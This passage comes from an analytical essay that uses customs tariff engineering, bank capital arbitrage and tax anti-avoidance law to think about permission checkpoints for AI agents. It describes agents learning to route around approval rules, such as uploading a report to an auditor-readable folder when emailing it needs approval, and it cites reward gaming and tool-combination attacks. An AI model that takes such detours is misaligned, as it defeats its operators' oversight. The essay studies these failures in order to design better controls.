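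The agency had no good way to find the others. The auditors examined 2.5 million import records from early 2016. Of the forms with one description and one code, 74% had a description too vague to show whether the code was right. In *Customs Duties*, a statement to another committee, the Auditor General added that the agency did not compare the goods with the form at the border (Ferguson, 2017). It released the goods to keep trade moving and confirmed the duties within five days.

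Importers could correct their forms for up to four years. In 2014–15 they made about 200,000 changes that brought refunds totalling $136 million, and about 20,000 that required extra payments totalling $55 million. This imbalance is what one would expect if people look harder for mistakes that cost them money, although some of the changes had nothing to do with classification, and a careful importer may well overpay at first to avoid trouble. The agency also found it difficult to tell whether a correction was justified, because the descriptions on the original forms were so vague.

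The penalties did little to deter importers from giving inaccurate information. They were $150 for a first offence, $225 for a second and $450 after that. The agency issued 16,000 penalties in 2014–15, for fewer than one in a thousand transactions. The average was $151, so nearly all must have been for first offences. The agency estimated that each additional compliance officer could find unpaid duties, taxes and interest worth 4 to 11 times the officer's salary.

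### What an agent's checkpoint could borrow

Tie-break rules applied in a set order would help with actions that fit two categories. When the finance team's agent uploads the quarterly report to a folder that the auditors can open, the action is both "write" and "send outside". Under the customs rules, the more specific category would apply. Every upload is a write, but only some give outsiders access, so this one would count as "send outside" and wait for approval. Yan's system reaches the same result by applying the strictest matching rule.

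The essential character test would be dangerous for agents, however. Suppose an agent runs a script that reads a thousand files, corrects their formatting and posts one of them to a public website. The script is mostly reading and writing if judged by bulk or quantity, as officials judged Jumpsie. Customs can ignore a comb in a doll's box without causing harm, but the single post might be the only part of the script that matters. Yan's strictest rule works better at this step, though it requires more prompts.

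Advance rulings suit agents well because agents act so quickly. A reviewer can spend a week deciding how to label a mail tool and publish the reasons, and the checkpoint can then look up the answer in a fraction of a second. Making sure the ruling still applies is harder. Judge Barzilay could compare a sample of Mole Man with the pictures on the packaging, but a tool on a remote server can change overnight while keeping its name and description. A ruling would have to cover one exact version of the code, and the checkpoint would need some way to confirm that the server was still running it.

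Customs officials can also take longer to settle a category than a checkpoint can. They can hold a container and open it, or release the goods, as Canada does, and bill the importer later. A refund could repair most of the harm to Toy Biz, even years late. Nobody can recall a draft with unreleased figures once a newspaper has it. An operator could reasonably let an agent buy office chairs before checking the category, if the shop accepts returns, but it has to settle the category of an outgoing message before the message is sent.

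## Why do fixed categories reward redesigning an action?

Fisman and Wei's figures suggest that Chinese importers falsely declared one kind of furniture as another. An importer can sometimes get the same tax saving honestly by changing the goods until they fit the lower-taxed category. This is regulatory arbitrage, and checking labels more carefully does not stop it.

*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) quotes law professor Victor Fleischer's 2010 definition of regulatory arbitrage, in which a party manipulates the structure of a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Fleischer's abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), adds that the change must not alter the underlying economics too much. Pollman also describes how Pandora, an internet radio company, bought a broadcast station to count as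 a mixed business and pay lower royalties. Pandora actually owned the station, whereas the poker companies' pet shops never sold any pet food.

A redesigned action gets around a rule only if its effect stays much the same. Otherwise, the redesign may be what the rule was meant to encourage, as when a fuel tax leads a carmaker to build cars that burn less fuel. An agent that can't email a quarterly report to auditors without approval might save the email as a draft for the user to send, which is safer and should please the operator. But if the agent pushes the report to a repository that the auditors can open, they still get it without approval.

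### Why a boundary creates an incentive

Suppose an act costs *t*₁ under the heavier rule and *t*₂ under the lighter one, counting delay and trouble as well as money. Let *d* be the cost of redesigning the act, including any loss of usefulness. Redesign pays if

*d* < *t*₁ − *t*₂

*d* is large for an act far from the boundary and close to zero for an act right beside it, but crossing saves the full difference in either case. Moving the boundary only changes which acts are beside it. The incentive shrinks if the two rules become more alike or if the treatment changes gradually as the act changes, but a policy that can only allow, ask or refuse has little room for gradual change.

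This assumes that there is something near the boundary. Nobody can cheaply turn a live horse into a steel pipe, so a tariff could tax the two very differently without tempting anyone. The trouble comes where one act can easily substitute for another, and in finance substitutes are always available. *Regulatory Arbitrage Using Put-Call Parity* (2005) starts from a theorem about four instruments: a share, a risk-free bond, a call option (the right to buy the share at a set price) and a put option (the right to sell it at that price). In its simplest form,

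share + put = call + bond

where the bond pays the set price on the day the options expire. Either side leaves the investor with the set price or the share's value, whichever is higher. Anyone with three of the instruments can therefore construct the fourth, and a law that restricts shares but forgets options leaves a second way to hold the same position.

Unlike ordinary price differences, such opportunities don't disappear as people use them. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) explains why. Suppose a bank can hold either a $100 share or an equivalent derivative, and the capital it must set aside adds 1% to the cost of the share but only 0.5% to the cost of the derivative. The share then costs $101 in total and the derivative $100.50. Trading can bring the underlying prices together, but it can't remove the 50-cent difference, which comes from the regulation and lasts as long as the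 two charges differ.

### Ford's disposable seats

The United States charges a 2.5% duty on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons" and 25% on vans for carrying goods. Ford and customs disagreed over which rate applied to vehicles with seats that no passenger ever used, and the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, ruled on the dispute in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019).

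From 2009, Ford imported passenger and cargo versions of the Transit Connect from Turkey. It shipped both with a second row of seats and declared both as passenger vehicles. After the cargo vans cleared customs but before they left the port, contractors unbolted the rear seats, covered the footwell with a steel panel and laid a cargo mat. They recycled the seats or threw them away. Customs found that removing the seats took less than a minute and covering the floor took less than five.

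The duty on a van with a declared value of $20,000, for example, would be $500 with the seats and $5,000 without them. Any redesign that cost less than the $4,500 difference was therefore worth considering, and Ford made its redesign cheaper over time. The first cargo vans had much the same rear seats as the passenger version. Ford then removed the headrests and the folding mechanism, and later four of the seven wires in the seatback. It also switched to a cheaper fabric and stopped painting the visible metal.

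Customs ruled in January 2013 that the vans were cargo vehicles. Ford sued and won at the Court of International Trade, which judged the vans by their condition on arrival. They had rear seats, belts, child locks and carpeted footwells, and the judge thought it did not matter what Ford did with the seats afterwards. He considered this legitimate tariff engineering, the practice of designing goods to qualify for a lower duty.

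The Federal Circuit reversed the decision. It reasoned that "principally designed" means chiefly intended, so a court applying this heading has to consider the maker's intended use for the vehicle. The van's structure favoured Ford, since it shared a chassis and drivetrain with the Focus, a passenger car, but the interior and Ford's plans did not. Ford built each van to order, and before making the vans in dispute it had contracted to have every rear seat removed. One digit of the identification number marked the vans to be stripped at the port. Ford advertised the van as a cargo vehicle in its brochures. The judges called the seats a sham and applied the 25% rate.

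The Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. In March 2024, Ford agreed to pay $365 million in a settlement that also covers allegations that it understated the value of some vehicles, though nobody has determined liability, according to the Justice Department's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. Ford told Reuters that it disagreed with many of the government's characterisations (*Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case*, 2024).

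About $183.5 million of the $365 million settlement was for lost duties and the rest was penalties, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024). Ford therefore paid roughly twice what the government said it had saved. An importer that faced the same terms and expected to be caught less than half the time would still save money on average, leaving aside legal fees and the cost of the seats.

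### Dark sugar and loose pearls

Older cases supported Ford's lawyers. In the 1870s the United States taxed sugar by its colour, which officials compared with numbered sample bottles from the Netherlands. The duty was 1.75 cents a pound on the darkest sugar and 2 and 2.25 cents on the next two grades, and each rate was then raised by a quarter. Colour had been a fair guide to quality under older manufacturing methods, but newer equipment could produce sugar that was both dark and very pure. Customs suspected makers of darkening sugar on purpose and began to reclassify dark sugar that a chemical test showed to be quite pure.

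The U.S. Supreme Court stopped this in *Merritt v. Welsh* (1881). Congress had made colour the test for the duty, so customs could not use purity instead. Even if makers did darken the sugar to avoid duty, the Court asked, "has not a manufacturer a right to make his goods as he pleases?" If the test was a poor one, Congress could change it. The Court did not rule on sugar that someone had coloured after manufacture to avoid duty, which would have been closer to a disguise.

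The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Citroen* (1912) made that distinction more explicitly, in a case about loose pearls that were suitable for a necklace. An importer can't escape a duty "by disguise or artifice", but goods that don't fit the higher-duty description aren't charged the higher rate just because someone made them to get the lower one.

| | Sugar | Pearls | Vans |
|---|---|---|---|
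| Year of the ruling | 1881 | 1912 | 2019 |
| Basis of the category | Colour | Whether set or strung | What the vehicle is principally designed for |
| Lower rate | 1.75 cents a pound, before the surcharge | 10% | 2.5% |
| Higher rate | 2 or 2.25 cents a pound, before the surcharge | 60% | 25% |
| Form at the border | Dark but pure | Loose, though suitable for a necklace | Rear seats already due for removal |
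| Rate the court applied | Lower | Lower | Higher |

The clearest difference between the Ford and sugar cases is the wording of the categories. Colour is a physical property of the sugar, whereas "principally designed" refers to somebody's purpose. The temporary seats alone do not explain why Ford lost, because the sugar's colour was nearly as temporary and refiners could remove it after customs. The Federal Circuit relied on the words "principally designed" and did not decide whether the seats were a disguise. *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a post on a customs law blog, therefore tells importers that tariff engineering remains lawful.

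The boundary between arbitrage and mislabelling therefore depends on how people write the category. Under the trial court's reading, Ford's label was true and the company had cleverly redesigned its van. The appeals court read the category differently and found the label false for the same van.

### A credit line one day short of a year

Bank regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. Banks must fund part of their assets with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Under the first Basel accord, agreed by an international committee of regulators in 1988, the amount of capital depended on broad risk categories. Loans to ordinary companies counted in full toward an 8% requirement, so a bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 loan whether the borrower was solid or close to failure.

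An unused credit line counted toward a bank's capital requirement at half its value if it ran for more than a year, and not at all if it ran for a year or less. A bank that promised a company $100 million for 366 days therefore needed $4 million of capital, while the same promise for 364 days needed none. So banks offered 364-day lines and renewed them. The shorter promise is slightly safer for the bank, which can decline to renew it, but not by enough to justify a $4 million difference in capital.

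Banks also changed which loans they kept. Moneyterms' glossary entry *Regulatory arbitrage* explains that a bank could sell its safe loans and keep the risky ones, or package loans into securities that took them off its books while it still bore the losses if borrowers defaulted. Other banks changed how they funded themselves. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, describes instruments that count as debt for tax and as equity for capital rules. She argues that this inconsistency isn't always a problem, because the two sets of rules may classify instruments for different reasons.

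Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, whose work Partnoy cites, studied one such instrument, trust-preferred securities, and found that the banks issuing them were mainly those constrained by the capital requirement. Banks that would have held enough capital anyway had no reason to issue them.

The second accord, in 2004, allowed large banks to estimate risks with their own models. This made the categories much finer, but it also meant that banks measured their own risks, and lower estimates meant lower capital requirements. In 2017 the Basel Committee added a floor, so the total a bank uses can't be less than 72.5% of the total under the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, it must then hold $5.8 billion of capital instead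 of $4.8 billion.

The floor limits what a bank can gain from a favourable estimate without anyone having to prove the estimate wrong. It is crude, because a bank whose assets really are that safe must also hold the extra capital. The same reforms gave most unused credit lines a single weight regardless of length, which removed the reason to limit them to 364 days.

### Looking past the form

Courts in tax cases have gone further and disregarded the form of some transactions altogether. The leading American case is *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she had the shares moved into a new company and received them when she dissolved it, six days after its creation. She then sold them and reported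 a capital gain, which was taxed less. The law exempted transfers made in a corporate reorganisation, and each of her steps matched its wording.

The Court accepted that taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But it held that this was not a reorganisation in the sense Congress meant, because the new company had no business to conduct and existed only to pass on the shares. The decision is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the sugar case, but it can be reconciled on the wording, because "reorganisation", unlike "colour", implies some purpose.

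Courts have since developed several tests to separate transactions with a real business purpose from those done largely for tax reasons (Borek, Frattarelli and Hart, 2014, *Tax Shelters or Efficient Tax Planning?*). Congress wrote one version into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, the transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

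Other countries have general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authorities cancel a tax benefit even when the arrangement satisfies every specific provision. Canada adopted one in 1988. Britain adopted a narrower one in 2013, which applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

### When a rule costs less than a standard

These remedies replace a rule with a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge or official gives a standard its content afterwards. For example, "do not exceed 90 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive dangerously" is a standard.

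Kaplow's main result is that the better choice depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, and a standard costs *S* and *s*. Rules take more work to write (*R* > *S*) but less to apply (*r* < *s*). Over *n* cases, the rule is cheaper if

*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*)

If a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, and a standard costs 10 to write and 4 per case to apply, the rule is cheaper after 30 cases. This comparison counts only the cost of writing and applying the law. Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

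The usual objection to standards is that people can't predict how they will be applied. Ford can't price its vans if it can't tell which duty rate applies until a court has examined its brochures. The Supreme Court made the same complaint in 1881, when it called uncertainty and ambiguity "the bane of commerce" and warned against giving customs officers discretion.

In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the tax scholar David Weisbach objected that Kaplow's comparison doesn't suit tax law because it treats the frequency of a transaction as fixed, while taxpayers choose their transactions. If a simple rule undertaxes a rare transaction, more taxpayers will make that transaction. Lawmakers then have to write more rules for cases that would otherwise hardly ever come up, and the law grows until few people can predict what it requires. A standard reserved for abuses lets them keep the ordinary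 rules short. In later work, Weisbach also doubted that much is lost if uncertainty discourages tax planning, since the planning produces little of value for anyone but the taxpayer.

The first half of this reply is convincing. The second half is weaker because some people who act close to a category's boundary have unusual but genuine reasons to, and they face the uncertainty too.

### Agents that look for another route

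An AI agent can behave like the banks without wanting to avoid anything. Developers train agents to finish tasks. If actions in one category run immediately and those in another wait for a person (or, in some designs, incur a higher charge), an agent can finish more tasks by using the first category, and training can favour it for that reason alone.

Suppose the finance team's agent emails the quarterly report in 90% of training runs and uploads it to the shared folder in 10%. Every upload succeeds, but only 60% of the emails get approval before the run times out. The developers keep the successful runs and train the next version to imitate them. If the imitation is exact, each round multiplies the odds of an upload by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. After five rounds the agent uploads the report 59% of the time, and after ten rounds 95%. Every run is labeled correctly, and the shift can occur without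 the model learning anything about approvals.

Real training is messier than this, but the general tendency is well documented. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It didn't finish the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players. In an example closer to present-day agents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 read evidence in whatever way let it continue its task. Neither case involved a model choosing between permission categories, so they support the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

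Ford needed engineers, a seat supplier and a contract at the port, and it had to recover those costs from the duty it saved. An agent may need only a few seconds to find a second tool, so *d* is tiny and even a short delay can exceed it. Fleischer lists legal, business, professional and ethical constraints on arbitrage, and Pollman adds that companies can lose public approval if they take it too far. An agent has no licence to lose and pays no fines. Its developer and operator might face those penalties, but they may not know which route the agent took.

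On the other hand, no government can make a company indifferent to its tax bill, but a developer can make an agent nearly indifferent to waiting for approval by scoring a run that stops and waits as highly as one that finishes. In the example above, the odds would then stay the same. This works only if the people who train the model allow for the delays that operators will later impose, and an operator who buys a finished agent has to accept the habits it already has. The operator can still explain what a rule is for. A tax authority gains little by explaining a provision's purpose to a hostile taxpayer, but an agent that has learned to follow instructions may respect a rule's purpose as well as its wording.

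The checkpoint can also apply a fairly direct equivalent of substance over form by treating the email, the upload and the push alike if they would let the same people read the report. Kaplow's arithmetic suggests keeping fixed rules for the calls an agent makes thousands of times a day and using a broader standard for unusual ones. The standard's unpredictability would do less harm here than in commerce, since an agent whose upload is refused loses a few seconds, whereas a company could lose a factory. The harm is greater if the standard holds up so many harmless actions that people start approving them without looking.

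Operators could also learn from the routes agents take around a rule. Partnoy observes that avoidance shows a rule is more burdensome than the detour. If uploads rise just after a team begins to require approval for email, the team should suspect that the two categories cover the same act. Under its settlement, Ford must for five years ask customs for a ruling on certain vehicles it has not previously imported. An operator could similarly require a person's approval the first time an agent takes a new route after a refusal, and then decide whether that route needs the same rule as the old one.

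## Can a fixed list cover what an open-ended agent may do?

Some people argue that a fixed list can't govern an agent that chooses its own actions, because nobody could have listed beforehand the new routes it finds. An operator who has a person approve each new route accepts that nobody did list them.

### The argument from unlistable actions

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, give the usual reasons. A reviewer can find every call that conventional software makes by reading its code. An agent's calls aren't in its code, because a model picks a tool while it works and writes the arguments itself. The customer also decides which tools the agent has. The company that sells the permission system therefore can't enumerate the actions, even in principle. (Both work at Aurite AI, which is piloting such a system, and their paper explains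 a design without measuring its results.)

The number of possible actions grows quickly even for a modest agent. If the finance team's agent can email any of 1,000 files to any of 1,000 contacts, it can send a million different emails, not counting variations in wording or emails with a second recipient. With 20 tools and ten steps, it can make about 10 trillion different sequences of tool calls.

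Nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions in advance, but a fixed list of categories could still cover them, because people can sort things without listing them first. For example, nobody can list all the whole numbers, yet every one is either odd or even. Oswal and Cadeddu also keep lists. They let each customer write its own, and they refuse and record any action that isn't on it.

### Sorting by effect

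The best reply to the argument is to sort actions by their effects on the world, since there may be only a few kinds of effect. *Small agents should know what their tools do* uses four kinds and tests them on an office assistant and an online shop.

| Effect | In the office | In the shop | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure: computes from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Estimate a delivery | Skip it if the answer is already known |
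| Read: changes nothing | List emails | Look up an order | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write: someone can correct it later | Move a meeting | Add an item to the basket | Read the current state first |
| Destructive: nobody can take it back | Send an email | Place an order | Wait for the user's confirmation |

The same four rules work in both places. If the operator connects a hotel-booking tool, the tool needs a label but the policy doesn't need a new rule. The operator can also add questions, such as whether an action sends anything outside the organisation. Each question has a yes-or-no answer for every action, so *n* questions divide all possible actions into at most 2ⁿ categories and leave none out.

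The small language models in the experiment handled new tools less well than the rules did. After training on office tools, they asked for confirmation much less often in the shop, because they had learned to associate asking with particular tool names. A checkpoint outside the model avoids this problem if it reads the effect label and applies the rule itself.

The drawback of this reply is that its categories are very broad. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of 16 models. In one experiment, the models made 8,079 writes to apps they had not been given for the task. By type of web request, 97.1% of these writes sent or created something, 1.8% removed something and 1.1% edited something. The most common write was an email or text to the person who had asked for the work. A payment or a public post would normally count as sending or creating something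 too, so a single rule for that category would have to treat messages, payments and posts alike.

### Coverage and uniformity

A list's *coverage* trades off against its *uniformity*. Coverage is the share of actions that have a category. Uniformity is the share that would get the right decision if each category had the best single rule for it. Adding an "everything else" category gives any list full coverage, but that category is likely to contain actions that need different decisions.

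Suppose the finance team's agent takes 100 actions in a week. If the team could examine each one, it would let 90 run and make 10 wait for approval. Sorted by effect, they look like this:

| Effect | Actions | Should run | Should wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Changes someone can undo | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| Changes nobody can undo | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Leaves the organisation | 10 | 6 | 4 |

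Let *n* be the number of actions in a category and *m* the largest number of them that deserve the same decision. Even the best rule gets *n* − *m* of them wrong, so the whole list produces at least

Σ(*n* − *m*) = 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9

wrong decisions, which is a uniformity of 91%. Seven of those nine are actions that should have waited, because the rule with the fewest errors lets outgoing messages run. A cautious team would make those wait as well. Then only 3 actions would wrongly go through, but the agent would interrupt someone needlessly 8 times.

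Suppose the team instead writes twenty narrow categories that cover 90 of the 100 actions, and all the actions in each category should get the same decision. Of the other ten actions, 8 should run and 2 should wait. A rule for "everything else" would either wrongly let the 2 through or prompt needlessly for the 8. For this week's actions, that is better than the four effects. But the team has twenty-one rules to maintain, and if it connects new software next month, "everything else" may become the largest category. The four effects would still cover every new action. Narrow categories therefore suit an agent whose tools rarely change, but broad ones are better if the tools change often.

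If the assigner labels every action correctly, splitting a category can never increase the minimum number of wrong decisions. This seems to favour ever finer categories, but only under that condition.

### A taxonomy tested for coverage

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both coverage and labelling in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. Their taxonomy, Act·ONOMY, is meant to describe what agents do, not to control it. It has three levels, with 10 actions (such as planning, retrieval and executing), 46 sub-actions and 120 leaf categories.

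The researchers started with 35 peer-reviewed papers and used a language model to extract 780 sentences about agents' behaviour. They set seven papers aside for testing and dropped eight as off-topic, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers. Their first list had 6 actions, taken from an existing theory of agent design. The model then proposed a category for each sentence, and six of the researchers accepted, renamed, replaced or discarded its suggestions. The list grew to 13 actions before they merged some. One version had an "Unclassified" category, but they moved its contents into the main categories for the final version.

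The researchers applied the final list to the 116 sentences from the papers set aside. They found no new actions, and any new sub-actions were minor variations on existing ones. This is encouraging, but the test was not fully independent, because they had already used 30 of those sentences to sharpen their definitions and a language model decided whether each sentence fitted. When they also tried the list on 3,455 descriptions from 211 papers, the upper two levels stayed fairly stable, but new behaviours kept appearing at the lowest level.

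The researchers therefore made the list extensible. A software tool compares new behaviour with the list and, if nothing fits, proposes a new category and where to put it. Users can add the category to their own copy immediately and submit it for the shared list, which the researchers publish in numbered versions.

The finer categories were much harder to apply. When two people labelled 90 quotations from agents' records, they chose the same action for 86% of them, the same sub-action for 48% and the same leaf for only 30%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, fell from 0.81 to 0.44 to 0.27. If an operator wrote a separate rule for each leaf, which rule applied would depend heavily on who did the labelling.

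By contrast, the top-level categories can cover actions well for research but still be too broad for permission rules. One of the ten, "grounding", includes asking a user to clarify a request, running code and moving a robot arm. A researcher could reasonably group these to measure how much an agent interacts with the world, but no permission rule could sensibly treat all three alike.

### Tools that run code

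A shell runs any command the agent types, and a code interpreter runs any program it writes. NIST's taxonomy puts both under a single type, "running code". That category contains nearly all the others, because a program can do almost everything on the finance team's list. It can read the accounts, delete a folder, pay someone through a bank's web service or send the quarterly report to a newspaper.

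Reading code to label what it will do works for a short command that lists the files in a folder, but no algorithm can label every program correctly. Franco and Gershenson (2026) show this in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* by applying Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science. With fixed limits on memory and running time, correct labelling becomes possible in principle, but the computation can take impractically long.

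This result is less damaging than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checkpoint that blocks every dangerous program and no harmless ones. A checkpoint can still stop every dangerous program if it treats every program it can't analyse as dangerous. This would cause needless prompts, which could be frequent because a coding agent may run programs all day.

The operator can also restrict what the code can reach. If a program runs in a sandbox with no network connection and a copy of the files, it can't pay anyone or send the report outside, whatever its code is. The operator can then label the sandbox without understanding the program. But without a network connection, the agent also can't download a software library it needs, so most operators will want to allow some access, and each exception brings back some of the uncertainty.

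### Clicks

Some agents operate a screen as a person would, with a mouse and keyboard. In *SeeClick* (2024), an early system of this kind, a click is two numbers between 0 and 1 that give its position as a share of the screen's width and height. A click at (0.5, 0.8) might open a menu on one screen and submit a payment on the next, even though the call is identical in both cases.

The labeller therefore has to look at the screen. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) sorts such actions by consequences, including changes to the interface, changes for the user and whether the user can reverse them. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) has labels for immediate results, such as "open", "create" and "deselect". It also needs "none" for actions with no effect and "unknown" for those that no other label clearly fits. That scheme applies to recordings, where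 the labeller can see what happened next, whereas at a checkpoint the decision has to come before the click.

Even a correct label may become wrong before the agent acts. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) explains that most screen-operating agents choose an action from what they saw before or at the start of a reasoning step, and that the screen can change while they compute. If a new window pushes the buttons down, a click at the same coordinates may land on "Delete" instead of "Save". A checkpoint that relied on the same screenshot would also miss the change. It would have to check which button is under the pointer at the moment of the click, and on an unfamiliar website it would still have to rely on the button's name.

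### Tools that are harmless apart

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) uses an example to show why checking each add-on separately isn't enough. A research assistant that can only read files can't leak them, and neither can a helper that can only use the network. Once a user installs both, the agent can read a file with one and send it out with the other.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that components which can't reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together. The smallest example needs three capabilities and one rule, under which the first two together produce the third. If every forbidden result followed from a single capability, checking the tools one by one would be enough.

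Experiments suggest that agents do combine tools in this way. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested pairs of add-ons in which the first finds a target and the second can act on it. Attacks never succeeded with the first alone, and succeeded 1.4% of the time with the second alone. With both installed, the average success rate was 33.6% in one version of the test and 35.9% in another. Rates varied greatly by model, exceeding 90% for DeepSeek-V4 in both versions.

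Counting the tools in each category is a poor measure of risk. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which sorts 177,000 MCP tools by whether they perceive, reason or act, notes that some actions are harmful only in combination. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* similarly requires testing the whole system for actions that emerge when several agents work together.

Listing every dangerous combination would be tedious. OpenFirma's 44 classes form 946 pairs and 13,244 groups of three. But an operator can again ask a few general questions, this time about the session. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison, who warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to strangers' content and a way to send messages out, all at once. A checkpoint can record which of these three conditions the session has met. If *S* is the set of possible records,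 the labelling function becomes

*c* : *A* × *S* → *K*

With three yes-or-no conditions, *S* has only eight members, so the list stays short. But ordinary email meets all three conditions, since the mailbox holds private messages, some messages come from strangers, and the agent can reply. A rule against combining all three would stop the agent from answering email, and an exception for email would reopen the easiest route for data theft.

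### Retries, timing and other people

Suppose the agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the bank replies, so the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. If it tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes success, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it asks for a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. Each call has a correct label, but the label doesn't show whether the first payment went through. Agents often choose badly here. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites a study by Li in which leading agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

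These are three of the eight anomalies that Trofimov and Novikov describe. Others arise from timing. An agent with a €1,500 travel budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same moment. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it by €100. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a nonrefundable flight. In another, an agent sends a job offer while approval is pending, and approval is then refused.

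The last anomaly depends on what outsiders do. An agent may send a supplier an offer and withdraw it after the supplier has acted on it, which reverses the agent's step but not the result. A label for "send an offer" cannot specify what the supplier will do.

A finer scale from "reversible" to "irreversible" would not fix this, because effects differ in several independent ways. Repeating an addition to a counter changes the result, but the order of two additions doesn't matter. Repeating a file deletion changes nothing, but it matters whether the file is deleted before or after someone copies it. Whether order matters depends on both actions, so a label on one action can't express it. Trofimov and Novikov think a tool needs eight capabilities to prevent these anomalies, and MCP's hints can express only one of them, and only partly.

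Many of the remedies are changes to the tools. A payment tool can accept a unique number for each payment and ignore a second request with the same number. A travel site can give a quote or a temporary hold, so the agent can add up the costs before it buys. The only reliable way to control outsiders' reactions is to decide when they see the message.

### The same operation, allowed and forbidden

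In all these cases, something about the action or its surroundings changes its effect. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, instead kept the operation and its effect fixed and changed only whether someone had authorised it. For example, an agent may refund a customer $75 while an employee's authority to approve refunds up to $100 is active, but not after a manager has revoked that authority.

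Fifty scenarios, written with some help from AI, cover payments, patient records, software, education and documents. Each places one operation in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden. Three people with security experience labelled all 200 contexts independently, and all three agreed on 186. The test used 40 of the scenarios, which gave 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. A guardrail, a model that reviews an action before it runs, received the policy, the request and the evidence of authorisation. If it approved the request, the operation ran in a test environment.

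A system that considers only the operation must treat all four contexts of a scenario alike. For each operation, it either allows both forbidden requests or blocks both lawful ones, so it gets 80 of the 160 requests wrong whatever its rules. The eight guardrails performed as follows.

| Guardrail | Forbidden requests that ran (of 80) | Lawful requests that ran (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
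|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard, with a fixed taxonomy | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard sorts text by fixed categories of harmful content, and it did almost as badly as a system that ignored authorisation. Its categories don't separate an authorised refund from an unauthorised one, because neither contains anything offensive. The result shows how a list made for one purpose can fail when an operator relies on it for another. It doesn't test a good action taxonomy, since Qwen3Guard wasn't built to check permissions.

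The task may be harder than the two perfect scores suggest. Jing and colleagues also gave three of the models 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that store and check access permissions. Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, with one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. GPT-OSS Safeguard refused 174 of the 767 lawful requests, and Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden ones. Requiring both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve removed the one wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B alone allowed.

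The correct answers for these 1,215 requests came from OpenFGA and Cedar, ordinary programs that apply fixed rules. If an organisation keeps its permissions in a form that software can query, a checkpoint can look up whether the employee's authority is still active without relying on a model's judgement. "Refund" can stay on the list of categories as long as its rule checks those permissions. This is harder when the authorisation is in an email thread or was given only verbally.

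An operator can also approve one exact request at a time. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a signed pass that lets an agent carry out one specified request once. If the agent changes the file or the recipient, it needs a new pass. In effect, each category then has only one member, so none can be mixed. This would work for the quarterly report if the final file and the auditors' address are settled the day before. But a person or system has to review every request, which categories were supposed to make unnecessary, and nobody can issue a pass for an email the agent hasn't written yet.

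### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a more general reason why such lists leave hard cases. *Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts his example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, toy cars or a tank that serves as a war memorial. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the uncertain ones its penumbra. He used the term *open texture* for the way general language leaves such uncertain cases.

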